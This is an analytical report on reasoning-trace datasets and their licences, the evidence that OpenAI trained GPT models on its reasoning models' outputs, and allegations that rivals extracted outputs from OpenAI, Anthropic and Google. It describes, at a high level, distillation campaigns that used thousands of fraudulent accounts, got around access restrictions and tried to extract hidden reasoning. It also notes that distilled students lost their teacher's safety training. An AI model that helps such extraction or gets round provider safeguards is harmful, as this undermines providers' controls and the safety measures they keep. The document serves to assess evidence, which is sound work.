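| OpenR1-Math-220k | R1, run locally | 220,000 problems, from 800,000 traces | Apache-2.0 | Rights to the competition problems in NuminaMath 1.5 |
| OpenThoughts-114K | R1 | 114,000 | Apache-2.0 | Rights to problems from several coding collections |
| OpenThoughts3 | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | Apache-2.0 | Questions from GPT-4o-mini, forums and textbooks |
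| Bespoke-Stratos | R1 | 17,000 | Apache-2.0 for the 7B student; the dataset needs its own check | A student's licence does not cover its training data |
| s1K | Gemini Flash Thinking | 1,000 | Apache-2.0 | Google's terms, and rights to the problems |
| AM-DeepSeek-R1-Distilled | Mostly R1 | 1.4 million | Research use only | Mixed and overlapping sources |
| OpenThoughts mathematics subset used in 2026 | Inherited from OpenThoughts | About 30,000 | None on its card | Whether the original's Apache-2.0 notices still accompany it |
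| Fable 5 traces | Claude Fable 5 | 4,665 | AGPL-3.0 | Anthropic's terms, and private or third-party text |
| Fable 5 Cursor Traces | Claude Fable 5 | At least 5,000 examples | None given in *TraceForge* | Anthropic's terms, and how the contributor collected the traces |

The size and teacher model given here for Bespoke-Stratos come from *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1. Of the nine datasets, OpenR1-Math-220k has the simplest record of where its traces came from, because its compilers generated them with an open model they ran themselves. The rights to its problems still need a separate check.

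### What the base model adds

A student model built on someone else's weights remains subject to the licence on those weights. DeepSeek labels all six of its R1 students MIT. *Word Salad Chopper* takes this to mean that MIT terms apply regardless of the parent model. *Reasoning Denoiser* treats the 8B Llama student as also subject to the Llama 3.1 licence, and the 32B Qwen student as also subject to Apache-2.0. *Reasoning Denoiser*'s reading is safer, since DeepSeek can license its own changes but can't cancel Meta's or Alibaba's conditions. DeepSeek also names the parent models' licences on R1's release page.

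The difference matters most for the Llama students. Meta's licence requires distributors to display "Built with Llama", follow its acceptable use policy, and put "Llama" at the beginning of a derived model's name. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has "Llama" in its name, but not at the beginning. A company that fine-tunes this student and releases the result should not assume that following DeepSeek's naming pattern complies with the licence.

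The naming rule also covers models that a developer trains or improves with Llama's outputs. If the 70B Llama student generates traces used to train a Qwen model, that model's name may have to begin with "Llama" even though it contains none of Llama's weights. Zhao and colleagues scored responses for their dataset with a reward model based on Llama 3.1, and it isn't clear whether selecting data by those scores also counts as using Llama's outputs to improve a model.

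Other model families have their own conditions. Most of the Qwen models that Kou and colleagues checked in October 2026 were licensed under Apache-2.0, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had a separate Qwen licence. The licence for Huawei's openPangu models permits research but not use in the European Union. Kou and colleagues record the exact model and the date of the check, which avoids relying on a family's reputation.

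A base model may also have been trained on reasoning traces that its developer never disclosed. Kou and colleagues counted how often models write "wait". Of the models built from bases that rarely used the word, 13 of 14 fine-tuned on traces began using it, compared with 1 of 18 trained with RL alone. Qwen2.5-32B never wrote it in about 424,000 tokens, but the Qwen3.5-9B base wrote it about once per 1,000 tokens. A high rate in a base model is a reason to ask its developer whether the training data included reasoning traces. The rate can't identify the teacher, and a low rate doesn't rule one out, because one student trained on traces wrote mostly "but" and "perhaps" instead.

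### How reliable the labels are

Large audits have found that licence labels often change or lose their supporting documents as data moves into models and applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), the first of three studies by overlapping teams, examined 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a project used a model, the project's developers removed restrictive licence clauses by applying a permissive licence.

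The second study, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), checked whether 1,015 datasets labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD came with the documents those licences require. Only 3.5% included the full licence text, and 2.3% had both that text and a copyright notice. Of 58 models trained on datasets that had both, only 16 kept the notice. Missing files leave users without the notices these licences require them to preserve, but they don't prove that the publisher intended to withhold permission.

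The third study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed 232,270 chains, each consisting of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no clear licence. Of the chains that began with a dataset without a clear licence, 88.8% led to a model with a definite one. Share-alike conditions were still present in the application in 4.7% of cases, and permissive labels in 95.1%. Most of the cases in which a model gained a definite licence that its data lacked came from a few popular datasets, with the top 10% of the unlicensed datasets accounting for 89.5%.

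The figures cover only models that declare their training data, which are just 7.1% of those on Hugging Face. They are of limited use for reasoning traces, because the studies compare licence labels and would count an Apache-2.0 dataset of Gemini traces as permissive from the start. A trace audit also has to check the teacher model's terms, which ordinary licence metadata has no field for.

### What the law has not settled

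It is unclear whether anyone owns a trace. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the output. A trace that a model wrote without human editing may therefore have no copyright there. Rules differ in other countries, and people can still hold copyright in the problems, their edits to the traces, or an original selection of examples.

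If nobody owns the text of a trace, an MIT licence grants permission that users didn't need, and the AGPL condition on the Fable 5 set may have little legal force. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't claim ownership of what customers generate, so their restrictions on training rest mainly on contract rather than copyright.

A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a customer of Anthropic publishes traces, and a developer who has never had an Anthropic account downloads them. The customer may have broken the terms, but it is much harder to argue that the developer did. That argument is easier to make if the developer has an account, since the terms might cover output that someone else generated. The developer may also face legal risk if they asked the customer to collect the traces, because encouraging a breach of contract can itself be unlawful.

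The restrictions may be hard to enforce in court, even against a customer. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* cites the legal scholars Henderson and Lemley, who argue that many limits in AI companies' terms of use are legally fragile. A provider can still close an account or ask a host to remove a dataset without suing, and a business customer may refuse a model whose developer can't document its data.

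For copyrighted material such as competition problems or textbook passages, American developers often rely on fair use, a defence that courts decide case by case. According to the same paper, a court rejected the defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where the product arguably competed with the source of the data, while Meta won a partial judgment on fair use in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Fair use is not a defence to a claim that a customer broke a contract.

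How a developer obtained the data can matter as much as the training. *Don't Trust the Label* describes Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books that circulated under an MIT label. A federal court found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion. Traces may have no copyright owner, so the case doesn't decide whether someone who downloads them is liable. But it shows that a permissive label gives little protection when the uploader had no rights to grant.

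A developer who relied on a wrong licence label usually can't recover the loss from the uploader, because MIT and Apache-2.0 both provide the material without any warranty that it is free of other people's claims. Recording the teacher model, the source of its problem and the applicable terms with every trace at least lets the developer remove the affected examples and retrain the student.

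## Judging reports that OpenAI trained GPT models on its reasoning models' outputs

Nobody outside OpenAI can audit a GPT model in this way, because the company doesn't publish its training data. OpenAI has disclosed that it trained GPT-5.2 on synthetic data (data that AI models generate) from the o-series, its line of reasoning models starting with o1. The evidence that it trained GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on such data is weaker. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the data for any of the three models included full reasoning traces.

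### The Strawberry and Orion reports

In August 2024, the technology news site The Information reported on two models that OpenAI was developing. Strawberry could solve unfamiliar mathematics problems when it had time to think, and Orion was to be the flagship after GPT-4. According to the report, one of Strawberry's main uses was to generate training data for Orion, and this data could reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). OpenAI released Strawberry as o1 the following month.

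The report's unnamed sources didn't all support the same claims. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Strawberry AI is reportedly the secret sauce*, two people involved in the project described plans for a chatbot version of Strawberry, but only one said that OpenAI was already using Strawberry to produce data for Orion. That person was referring to the full-size model, while the planned chatbot version was a smaller one distilled from it. Even if the report is right, the o1 that customers used may not have generated any of Orion's data.

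In December 2024, The Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed people, reported that OpenAI was using data from o1 to help train GPT-5, which it identified as Orion. But in February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Orion was the internal name for GPT-4.5, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released a different model as GPT-5 six months later. The Journal's story is therefore further evidence about GPT-4.5, not GPT-5.

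Altman's identification of Orion as GPT-4.5 is "stated" evidence. The claim that o1 helped train GPT-4.5 also depends on the two press reports, so it counts only as "reported". OpenAI could have changed its plans for the data before it released the model, too.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4.5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes new techniques for training larger models "with data derived from smaller models" but doesn't name the smaller models. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest chat model yet, so they could include almost any earlier model, such as GPT-4o. The data could also have been ratings of answers instead of text for GPT-4.5 to imitate.

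SiliconANGLE (2025) read the sentence as a hint that OpenAI had used earlier models such as o3, but the surrounding text gives that reading little support. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* calls the methods "alignment techniques", and OpenAI says they made GPT-4.5 easier to steer, better at understanding nuance and more natural in conversation. These would be odd benefits to list if the main purpose had been to pass on o1's skill in mathematics and code.

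GPT-4.5's test scores also don't establish whether it was trained on a reasoning model's outputs. It scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini at high effort. DeepSeek's V3, whose training included an R1 model's outputs, scored 39.2%, so similar training could explain GPT-4.5's result. But OpenAI attributes the improvement to scaling up unsupervised learning, and a much larger model might have reached the same score without a reasoning model's outputs.

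GPT-4.5 also hallucinated less, as The Information's report had suggested it might. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its hallucination rate was 37.1%, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. But o1's rate was 44%, so imitating o1 is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement.

GPT-4.5 answers without first writing a reasoning trace. If OpenAI had ended its training with SFT on o1's full traces, GPT-4.5 would probably have learned to write traces, as the Qwen student in s1 did. If OpenAI did use o1's outputs, it probably shortened them, removed the traces or used the outputs earlier in training.

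### What Bubeck said at the GPT-5 launch

During the live broadcast that launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the company was experimenting with training techniques that make the most of its previous generation of models. According to Coconote's transcript, he said OpenAI had relied on o3 to produce a "synthetic curriculum" of high quality, which taught GPT-5 difficult subjects better than unprocessed web pages could have done. He added that the breakthrough was creating the right kind of data, designed to teach, and not merely more data.

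For a spoken claim, this is strong evidence, because a named employee was describing work he knew well on the company's own broadcast. thezvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive* reproduces a post in which another OpenAI employee called GPT-5 proof that synthetic data keeps working and praised Bubeck's team. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also told Forward Future that the company had used synthetic data for GPT-5, especially in areas like code. Chen didn't say which models had generated it, and Bubeck named only o3.

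A curriculum doesn't have to consist of reasoning traces. Before joining OpenAI, Bubeck led work on Microsoft's phi models, which learned partly from textbook-like material that larger models had written. He may have meant something similar here. He didn't say at which stage of training OpenAI used the material, but his comparison with the web suggests pre-training, where most web text is used. He also spoke of pre-training and reasoning interacting more deeply.

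Bubeck said this exchange between generations of models "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was surprised that the company would approve the phrase, because under its safety framework, sufficiently fast self-improvement is a reason to halt development. He also noted that Bubeck didn't seem to be describing an especially fast loop. Readers can't tell from the phrase how much of GPT-5's data came from o3.

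OpenAI's written documents are vaguer. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) compares GPT-5 with o3 but doesn't mention synthetic data. The GPT-5 system card lists three kinds of training data: public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". Willison described this passage as vague.

The card is compatible with Bubeck's statement. OpenAI introduces the list with "including", so the list may be incomplete, and material that researchers produced with o3 might fit the last category. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 and again for GPT-5.6.

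The missing mention of synthetic data means little, because OpenAI acknowledges using such data in a disclosure under a Californian law that took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes the disclosure as a short summary. In it, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI lists the same three kinds of data and adds that it also uses synthetic data, but doesn't name the models that generate it.

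### What OpenAI disclosed under European law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The official template has a section on synthetic data, which asks for the names of any publicly available models that generated it. OpenAI gave these answers in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026):

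| Model | EU release | Date of summary | OpenAI models named as sources of synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | GPT-5, o-series models and GPT-4 family models |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 |

The best evidence is the entry for GPT-5.2, which documents that OpenAI trained a GPT model on reasoning models' outputs. The later entries are less specific. GPT-5.4 and its successors can reason at length, but OpenAI doesn't say how much they reasoned when generating the data, or whether OpenAI kept their reasoning traces.

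OpenAI also states that none of the three models was modified or fine-tuned from an earlier one, so the older models contributed through the data they generated.

Each list of models begins with "including", so it may be incomplete, and the o-series could still have supplied data for GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also says it generates data with specialised internal and third-party models, which it doesn't name. These may write examples for reasoning and coding, among other purposes.

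The summaries also don't cover every model. GPT-5 came out a few days after the European rules took effect, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only a brief description of its data in the model card. The GPT-5.2 summary covers that model and later releases in its lifecycle, so it can't confirm what Bubeck said about GPT-5. For GPT-5.6, AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) found a summary for the Luna version but none for Sol or Terra.

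The most relevant disclosure for GPT-6.2 is the GPT-6 Astra summary, which OpenAI says also applies to later releases in the model's lifecycle. If these include GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI has documented that GPT-6.2 Astra learned from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. But OpenAI wrote the summary more than two months before releasing GPT-6.2, so the summary doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra generated any new data for GPT-6.2.

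Better compliance wouldn't fill all of these gaps because, as Maynard points out, the template doesn't require exact token counts or the proportion of data from each source. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the required detail varies by type of source to protect developers' trade secrets.

AI Accountability Lab gave the GPT-5.6 Luna summary 92.7% for transparency on synthetic and other data, its highest score for any section. The lab's wider review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), gave summaries from all developers an average grade of about C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. A developer can evidently complete the synthetic-data section well without revealing how much a reasoning model contributed.

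### A habit that spread through fine-tuning data

The best evidence about the stage of training comes from OpenAI's April 2026 investigation into why its GPT-5 models mentioned goblins and gremlins so often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to RL for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded a playful style. Some rewarded responses mentioned these creatures, so the model began to mention them more. OpenAI then used model-generated responses for SFT, which strengthened the habit.

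The Deep Feed (2026) reports that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of GPT-5.4's traffic but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Relative to traffic, the word was therefore about 78 times as common with that personality as without it.

OpenAI's explanation shows that model-generated text entered supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and that the company searched GPT-5.5's SFT data for the cause. It doesn't establish that the text included o-series traces. The same loop could arise if a GPT model were trained on its own responses, with or without the reasoning that came before them.

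### How the missing details affect the conclusion

OpenAI hasn't published the share of synthetic data that came from reasoning models, but that share would be hard to interpret on its own. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A dataset the size of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would make up less than 0.05% of that, yet SFT on those examples was enough to produce a reasoning model. The same amount of text might have had little effect if it had been mixed into pre-training.

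The form of the data matters at least as much. Bubeck's statement leaves several possibilities open, and the counting problem from the first section shows how they differ:

| What o3 might have written | Example | What it would mean for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | "That makes 25. Wait, 6 and 12 are on both lists…" | OpenAI distilled o3's reasoning, and GPT-5 could have inherited its way of searching for and correcting mistakes |
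| Answers without traces | "15 + 10 − 5 = 20" | GPT-5 learned from o3's results but saw little of how o3 recovered from errors |
| Lessons and exercises | An explanation of why numbers on both lists count twice, followed by similar problems | o3 acted more like a textbook author, and GPT-5's long reasoning came mainly from elsewhere |

OpenAI may also have combined these approaches, for example by training GPT-5 on lessons during pre-training and on traces during SFT. Another possibility for GPT-4.5 is that smaller models only judged its answers. Their judgments would then have affected which answers OpenAI reinforced, but would not have given GPT-4.5 any reasoning to copy.

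How much of its final ability GPT-5 could have inherited from o3 depends on the stage of training at which OpenAI used o3's outputs. If OpenAI used them in pre-training, they may have improved the knowledge and problem-solving that later training built on. If it used traces in a cold start, as Qwen did for its flagships, most of the final ability may have come from the RL that followed. If it used them in a large final round of SFT with little RL afterwards, much more of GPT-5's reasoning ability would come from o3.

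OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that RL teaches its models to reason. This makes it unlikely that the models learned to reason from imitation alone, but it doesn't rule out training on reasoning traces before the RL.

On current evidence, OpenAI most likely uses its reasoning models to write teaching material and some of its fine-tuning examples. It could easily have included raw reasoning traces, since it has the full text and its customers see only summaries. But no public document shows that it trained a GPT model on those traces.

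### Two comparisons

Microsoft has disclosed much more about its own use of an OpenAI reasoning model. Its *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) documents fine-tuning Phi-4, a 14B model, on more than 1.4 million prompts with reasoning demonstrations from o3-mini. A second version then went through a short round of RL. Microsoft therefore identifies the teacher, kind of text, amount and stage of training, as DeepSeek and Qwen do for parts of their own pipelines. Its results show that a model can learn to reason from o-series outputs, but they aren't evidence of what OpenAI did with GPT-5.

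There is much less evidence for a report about Anthropic. In *Scaling Laws*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus but decided not to release it, and instead used it to generate synthetic data and help with reward modelling for the new version of the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This would make economic sense, because Sonnet could improve without becoming much more expensive to run.

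Patel and colleagues give no source for the claim, named or unnamed, so it belongs at the weak end of the reported grade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contradicted it in January 2025, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. His denial may not cover the October 2024 update that Patel and colleagues discuss, because he dated the training to 9–12 months earlier, which fits the original June 2024 Sonnet better.

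Claude 3.5 Opus belonged to a generation of chat models, so even if the report is true, it describes training a smaller chat model on a larger chat model's outputs, not on a reasoning model's.

### The evidence for each claim

| Claim | Source | Grade | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry (o1) generated training data for Orion | The Information and The Wall Street Journal, with unnamed sources | Reported | A list of the models that generated GPT-4.5's data |
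| Orion became GPT-4.5 | Altman, according to Fortune | Stated | Nothing further needed |
| GPT-4.5 learned from data derived from smaller models | OpenAI's announcement | Documented | Settled, but the names of the models and the kind of data are missing |
| o3 wrote a synthetic curriculum for GPT-5 | Bubeck, in Coconote's transcript | Stated | A European summary or technical report for GPT-5, with samples of the curriculum |
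| GPT-5.2 learned from o-series outputs | OpenAI's European summary | Documented | Settled, but the share, form and training stage are missing |
| GPT-5.5 learned from GPT-5.4's outputs | OpenAI's European summary | Documented | Settled, but whether the data included traces is unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra learned from the outputs of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's European summary | Documented | Settled, but whether the data included traces is unknown |
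| GPT-6.2 Astra learned from the same three models | Inferred from the GPT-6 Astra summary | Not directly documented | A summary that names GPT-6.2 |
| OpenAI used model-generated responses for SFT | OpenAI's post on goblins | Documented | Settled, but a record of each response's author and whether it included a trace would show if reasoning was passed on |
| OpenAI trained a GPT model on raw o-series traces | No direct source | No evidence grade | Samples from the training data, or a direct statement from OpenAI |
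| Phi-4-reasoning learned from o3-mini's reasoning demonstrations | Microsoft's technical report | Documented | Nothing further needed |
| Claude 3.5 Opus generated data for the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Patel and colleagues, without a named source | Reported, and at least partly denied | A statement from Anthropic that covers the October 2024 update |

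## Judging allegations that a rival's reasoning was copied

OpenAI can train on its own models' full traces, but its rivals see only what its service returns. Since January 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each said that outsiders collected their models' outputs without permission. The accusers can use their records to show that someone collected outputs, and sometimes who did it, but not whether a rival trained a model on the text or how much the model improved. Claims about training that rest on these records therefore remain allegations.

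### OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek

In late January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. OpenAI did not publish this evidence. According to MindStudio's *AI model distillation attacks explained*, Microsoft's security team had reportedly also noticed large-scale data extraction by accounts linked to DeepSeek. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* notes that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, raised the matter publicly that month.

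OpenAI was more specific in a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China. Just Security summarises the memo as saying that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically harvested outputs. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* refers a little more cautiously to accounts "associated with" DeepSeek employees. In the memo, OpenAI accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, but said it does not allow customers to use its outputs to build imitations of its leading models.

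Employees of a rival might collect outputs to train a model, to grade one or to compare the two companies' products. The memo makes the accusation more plausible, but it doesn't establish what R1 was trained on.

### What DeepSeek says about its data

DeepSeek addressed part of the accusation in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company says it pre-trained V3-Base, the model underneath both V3 and R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. However, it found that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly.

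DeepSeek also says it did not intentionally add OpenAI-generated text in the last phase of pre-training, when developers often use their best data. It says the text in that phase also came from crawling the web. It adds that the pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so V3-Base had already been trained on many worked solutions before RL began.

DeepSeek therefore denies using OpenAI's outputs intentionally, but not that its training data contained them. The denial also covers only pre-training. DeepSeek has never disclosed the training data for the internal R1 model that helped train V3. V3 then helped prepare the data for the released R1. OpenAI's outputs could have entered through that internal model without contradicting anything DeepSeek has said about V3-Base, though no public evidence shows that they did.

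The company's RL run on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model older than o1, partly supports its account. It shows that a model can learn to reason better without having seen o1's outputs, but it doesn't show whether V3-Base had seen them.

### Why o1 was hard to copy directly

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and showed users only a summary of its reasoning. For the counting problem in the first section, a customer might have received the answer 20 and a note that the model had removed duplicates, but not the passage where the model corrected its mistake. A rival therefore lacked the text needed for SFT on o1's traces.

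The dates also make it unlikely that V3-Base learned to reason from o1. DeepSeek says the model's pre-training data ends in July 2024, two months before o1's release. Web pages in that data could have included answers from GPT-4 and other chat models, but not from o1. R1-Zero then developed its long traces during RL, without any SFT. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, R1's style of reasoning can be explained without help from OpenAI.

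o1's outputs were still useful for training even though its reasoning traces were hidden. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in November 2024 selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and using them to help train a 72B Qwen model. A developer can also use a strong model's answers to grade a student model's attempts in rejection sampling or RL. The student then learns from its own correct attempts and may show no sign of the stronger model's style.

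A model may learn to call itself ChatGPT from web pages, which have included many ChatGPT conversations since late 2022. Developers have to teach a model its own name, and it may still give the wrong one in response to some prompts. A model's claim to be ChatGPT is therefore not proof of copying, though some people have treated it as such.

A model's claim to be ChatGPT is weak evidence that its developer deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose 60% of models deliberately trained on those outputs would sometimes claim to be ChatGPT, compared with 40% of models that had only seen such text on the web. Someone who initially put the chance of deliberate copying at 20% would raise it to only 27% after seeing the claim. Even deliberate training on a chat model's answers would not mean that the developer had copied o1's reasoning.

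### Anthropic's account counts and Google's report

The most detailed accusation came in February 2026, when Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that this amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, cites his estimate. The table divides it in proportion to each company's exchanges:

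| Company | Exchanges | Implied tokens (billions) | Anthropic's stated grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 | Request records traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 32–85 | Request records that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 122–325 | Request records, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

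CNAS argues that even after dividing the total among the three companies, the volume would exceed R1's SFT dataset by orders of magnitude. This is wrong for DeepSeek, whose share comes to less than the 4.3 billion tokens in R1's dataset. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the tokens were suitable for training.

A small amount of data can still matter, since about 1,000 good traces were enough to turn a 32B chat model into a reasoning model. But Anthropic says DeepSeek also targeted other tasks besides reasoning, including grading answers and rewriting politically sensitive ones to avoid censorship. For Moonshot and MiniMax, Anthropic lists mainly coding and agentic tasks, although it says Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

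Anthropic's evidence that the three companies collected Claude's outputs is fairly strong. It cites several independent kinds of records and says other companies saw the same actors in some cases. Anthropic also says it caught MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports tighter export controls on China, and it has not released the records for others to check. Its post includes no reply from any of the accused companies.

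Anthropic later made a similar accusation against Alibaba, involving 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million interactions, according to a July 2026 CyberScoop article. That is more than it attributed to the other three combined. Alibaba has documented using QwQ-32B to teach Qwen3, but this doesn't rebut the accusation, because the documentation covers an earlier generation of models.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group published a report on Gemini in the same month as Anthropic's post. The report described a single campaign that aimed more than 100,000 prompts at the model's reasoning. Google named no company, so there was no accused company to reply. CNAS at first acknowledges that Google named no one, but later says that Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, attributed the activity to particular Chinese entities.

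### OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract what the company calls protected reasoning, the internal record a model keeps while it works on a task. The activity began in early July. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July, when the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The operators did not break into OpenAI's databases or read other people's conversations.

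OpenAI's claim about Moonshot is narrower than some headlines suggest. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the distillation activity to individuals working on Moonshot's behalf, and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, wrote more broadly that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve its own models. OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence for the attribution, and the company told CyberScoop it was withholding further details for security reasons.

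CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but its article contains no reply. Moonshot also did not respond before publication when CyberScoop contacted it in July about its Kimi K3 model.

If all 16,000 attempted requests had produced usable traces, the two days would have yielded a dataset about the size of Bespoke-Stratos, whose 17,000 traces were used to train a capable 32B student. But OpenAI has not shown how many attempts succeeded, or that Moonshot trained a model on any of the resulting traces. The similarity that Yang and colleagues measured between Kimi-K2 and Claude does not supply that evidence, because Kimi-K2 is an earlier Moonshot model and Claude is a different company's model.

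### Reuters' review of Chinese documents

For an investigation published by AsiaOne in November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents instead of relying on an accuser's records. The documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions and write code, companies building software to automate the process, and workers preparing the resulting data.

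Several cases count as documented, because the researchers described them in their own papers:

- The Shanghai Jiao Tong University project translated its o1 answers with GPT-4o mini and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages.
- Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
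- Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, and trained a smaller model on them.

These examples show that training on the outputs of American models is common in China and sometimes done openly, but not that DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax copied hidden reasoning traces. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are chat models with no hidden traces, and the o1 project used answers. A paper about a research model also doesn't show that the same data went into a company's main product.

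The documents don't show Beijing telling companies to distill American models either. It encourages distillation in general, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Distillation is legal and common in other countries too.

Reuters also couldn't determine how much distillation has contributed to Chinese developers' progress. A US official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

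### How much the exact traces are worth

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented an experiment on this question. An "Astra-class" teacher worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student, one on the reasoning summaries that users can see and the other on the exact traces, and gave both a short round of RL.

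These are the students' scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, in percent, as given in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The large budget allowed about 520,000 tokens, counted with a weighting, and the small one about 16,000:

| Benchmark | Stage | Budget | Summaries | Exact traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before RL | Large | 13.9 | 20.3 | +6.4 |
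| ExploitBench | After RL | Large | 26.2 | 36.0 | +9.8 |
| ExploitBench | After RL | Small | 18.0 | 13.6 | −4.4 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before RL | Large | 1.5 | 13.3 | +11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After RL | Large | 30.6 | 38.4 | +7.8 |

With the large budget, the student trained on exact traces always did better than the one trained on summaries. With the small budget, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, probably because the other student had learned to reason for longer than the budget allowed.

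RL helped more than access to the exact traces. On SEC-bench Pro, RL raised the summary student's score by 29.1 points, while exact traces added another 7.8 after RL. A developer that hides its traces therefore lowers a rival's performance somewhat, but a rival that can run RL may still get a strong model from summaries. The CoT-Proxy students also made large gains without any hidden traces.

OpenAI concludes that protecting exact traces limits the transfer of capability. The result supports this for long cybersecurity tasks, but OpenAI has an interest in the conclusion and tested it with only one starting model. The company says it will continue the work with other student models and training procedures. Results may also differ in fields that depend more on recalling facts.

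### Whether companies should hide traces

One argument for hiding reasoning traces is that a copied model may have the teacher's skills without its safeguards. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, makes this argument about coding and scientific abilities that could help attackers. For example, the models that DeepSeek itself trained on R1's outputs learned R1's reasoning but missed most of its safety training. Companies also want to protect an expensive product, and they would want to even if copying posed no danger.

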